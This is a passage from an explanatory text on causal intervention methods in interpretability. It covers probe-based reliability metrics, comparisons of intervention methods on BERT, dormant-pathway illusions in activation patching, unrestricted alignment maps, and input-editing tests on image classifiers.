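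Validation probes are separate classifiers that take no part in the intervention. One predicts the property the researcher wants to change, and another predicts a property that should stay the same. In "The boy with the keys", the first property is the grammatical number of "boy" and the second is the grammatical number of "keys". The two are independent in the probes' training data, so neither probe can use one property as a clue to the other.

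Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target. Selectivity measures how little it changed the other property, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word for a comparison with random labels. The formulas use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

completeness (counterfactual) = 1 − distance from the target value with 100% probability

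completeness (nullifying) = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance from equal probabilities

selectivity = 1 − distance between before and after / largest possible distance

Here k is the number of values the target can take. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that changes nothing cannot score well just by being selective.

Suppose an intervention is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 90%. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 70% to 50%, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 0.71 and reliability is 0.80. If the aim had been to erase the subject's number, the same 90% would give a completeness of only 0.2.

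The team tested six methods on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of projecting their weights out. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train a nonlinear probe and search for a small change to the activation that reverses the probe's prediction. The table gives each method's most reliable setting at BERT's final layer.

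| Method | Kind of intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Nullifying, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Nullifying, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

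AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, while the nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9, possibly because BERT represents the subject's number more linearly near the output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may also do more collateral damage, which fits the nonlinear methods' low selectivity at the final layer.

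The nullifying methods had the lowest completeness, and Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is nullifying itself. For a counterfactual intervention, a real sentence with the desired property exists, because "boy" can be changed to "boys". But no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so nobody knows what an activation with number erased should look like, and the validation probes were never trained on one.

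But completeness may be too harsh a measure. Suppose that after an erasure, the validation probe gives plural a probability of 95% for every sentence. Its answers no longer contain any information about the subject, but completeness is only 0.1. Researchers usually evaluate erasure by training a new classifier on the erased activations, and here that classifier would do no better than chance. In defence of the measure, BERT's own prediction stage also learned from ordinary activations, so it might treat the erased ones as plural too. Canby and colleagues care more about what the existing network does with an activation than about whether a new classifier could recover the property.

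They also tested whether reliable interventions changed BERT's behaviour. Without intervention, BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time. Methods generally lowered this accuracy more at their more reliable settings, and with AlterRep, BERT chose the wrong verb almost every time at most settings. One would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number. For a property that BERT ignores, the most reliable intervention should have no effect, so a large effect does not by itself show that an intervention is good.

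An intervention can be reliable without testing what the network uses. The method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) moves an activation along the gradient of the difference between two words' output scores, such as "are" and "is". On the Wikipedia sentences, its reliability was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. It doesn't use a probe to choose the direction, so a poor probe can't spoil the intervention. But the method directly raises the score for "are" relative to "is", so the resulting change of verb can't be evidence that the network chooses verbs by the subject's number.

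### Success through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching can change the output as intended along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their construction combines two perpendicular directions:

- a disconnected direction, along which the two inputs differ but which later layers ignore
- a dormant direction, which can change the output but has the same value for both inputs

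Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does not change the output. The illusory direction is their sum, divided by √2 to give it a length of 1. The inputs differ along this sum because of its disconnected part, and copying that difference also moves the activation along the dormant part, which changes the output.

In the two-number example used for steering, the later layer has weights (2, −1). It gives 0 for both the average false statement, (0, 0), and the average true one, (1, 2), so (1, 2) is a disconnected direction and (2, −1) is a dormant one. Their sum is (3, 1). Patching the true statement into the false one along (3, 1) moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and raises the output from 0 to 2.5, but copying both numbers would leave the output at 0. A researcher who tried only the patch along (3, 1) would wrongly think the network used this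 direction to tell true statements from false ones.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. An MLP layer computes a long list of numbers and then compresses it into a shorter output. As a result, many directions in the list have no effect on the output. In one experiment, a language model had to work out which of two people named in a sentence was receiving something. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

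They don't reject patching altogether, and they consider it less prone to the illusion in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. On the same task, DAS also found a direction there, and further experiments on the network's components supported that finding.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS co-developer Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves give an equivalent description that sounds less like an illusion, in which two parts of the layer both carry the property and their effects normally cancel. In the example, the part along (3, 1) raises the output by 2.5 and the perpendicular part lowers it by 2.5. On this view, the patch has isolated half of a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs,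 but the algebra alone cannot show which description is right.

Tanyel and Ayvaz extend the argument to cases where the whole activation does have an effect. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the later layer in the example computed second number − first number, copying both numbers would change the output by 1. Patching along the direction (−0.16, 0.99) would change it by 2.08, because the perpendicular part contributes −1.08. Optimizing for larger effects would favor that direction even though it doesn't isolate truth any better.

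Published results show the same excess. On CausalGym, DAS typically has two to three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS to aim for the change in output that the other input produces, and most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models at the last state before the output. Inside the network, ordinary DAS even had effects where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

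They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training. This comparison would expose the illusion in the two-number example. But it could miss a cause that has a backup elsewhere, so they test each place both alone and together with another region of the same layer.

### Maps that can fit any network

DAS usually looks for a direction or a small set of directions, but a network might represent a property in a more complicated way. Letting the method learn any transformation of the activation could capture such representations, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a transformation can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network. One of these conditions is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activation then identifies the input, so a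 flexible enough transformation can rearrange that information into whatever variables the algorithm uses.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When the transformations were unrestricted, networks with random weights scored almost perfectly on two tasks, including the one about names. Since those networks had learned nothing, the score couldn't show that they implemented the algorithm.

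This resembles the worry about large probes that memorise labels, but the transformations also worked on new test data, so memorising examples doesn't fully explain their success. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests restricting the method to linear transformations if there is good reason to think the network represents the property linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a transformation's accuracy against its complexity, and the paper offers no general rule for this.

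### Predicting a network without intervening

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know how a network will behave on new data. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognise balanced parentheses, such as "(())", on data that fit more than one rule. They could predict from the networks' attention patterns how the networks would behave on data unlike the training data. They present this as a challenge to the view that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

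*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows that correlation and intervention can give opposite results. Networks with sign-matching attention heads tended to be more accurate on unseen data, but switching these heads off raised accuracy. Networks with heads that detected violations of the nesting rule also tended to be more accurate, and switching those heads off did reduce accuracy.

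The sign-matching heads are useful for choosing between trained networks, which requires only prediction, but adding such heads to improve a network would probably make it worse. These networks are also very small and perform an artificial task, so the pattern may not predict behaviour in a large language model.

Causal tests can help with prediction too. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally better predicted whether a model's answer would be correct. The relationship disappeared once interchange intervention accuracy was close to 1. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but were weak predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

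### Intervening on the input

A researcher can also change the input instead of editing the activations, which avoids having to find where the network represents the property. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change one property of a photograph in small steps and record the classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step, so a score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step.

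One classifier was trained on photographs of dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on the original mix. When the fur of a light-coloured dog was gradually darkened, the predictions of both biased classifiers changed with the fur colour, while the unbiased one still predicted "dog". Darkening the background instead changed none of the predictions.

For this photograph, the unbiased classifier's score was 0.0099, close to the biased classifiers' 0.0109 and 0.0110, because its output also moved without crossing the threshold. The difference was clearer across all the test photographs of dark cats, where the unbiased classifier averaged 0.0015 and the biased ones averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031.

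This method works without access to a network's weights, and people can look at the edited photographs to check that nothing else has changed. An image editor may change correlated properties by mistake, such as the shape of the ears along with the fur. Editing the input also doesn't show which layer or direction represents the property. A researcher still needs to intervene on the activations to find that out.

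### Homework in the network and homework in the class

Suppose a neural network learned to predict exam results from Professor X's records and gives the same predictions as the linear classifier. Two students both have a grade of 1, but the first has a homework score of 0.5 and the second 1.5. A researcher patches the network's representation of homework from the second student's run into the first student's run. The first student's predicted chance of passing falls from 50% to 16%. Validation probes confirm that the represented homework score changed and the represented grade did not.

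This would be good evidence that the network relies on the homework score and counts extra homework against a student. The result would be the same under any of the three accounts of the class, because the network would have learned from the same records in each case.

Penzel and Denzler separate the network's output from the true label in their causal diagram. The distinction matters because an intervention can change the output without changing the label. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin in which colourful patches appeared only beside harmless moles. When they added such a patch to photographs of melanomas, one classifier's output changed from melanoma to harmless. The intervention showed that this classifier relied on the patch, but placing a real patch beside a melanoma would not make it harmless. Likewise, Professor X would still need an experiment with students to find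 out whether homework helps them pass.
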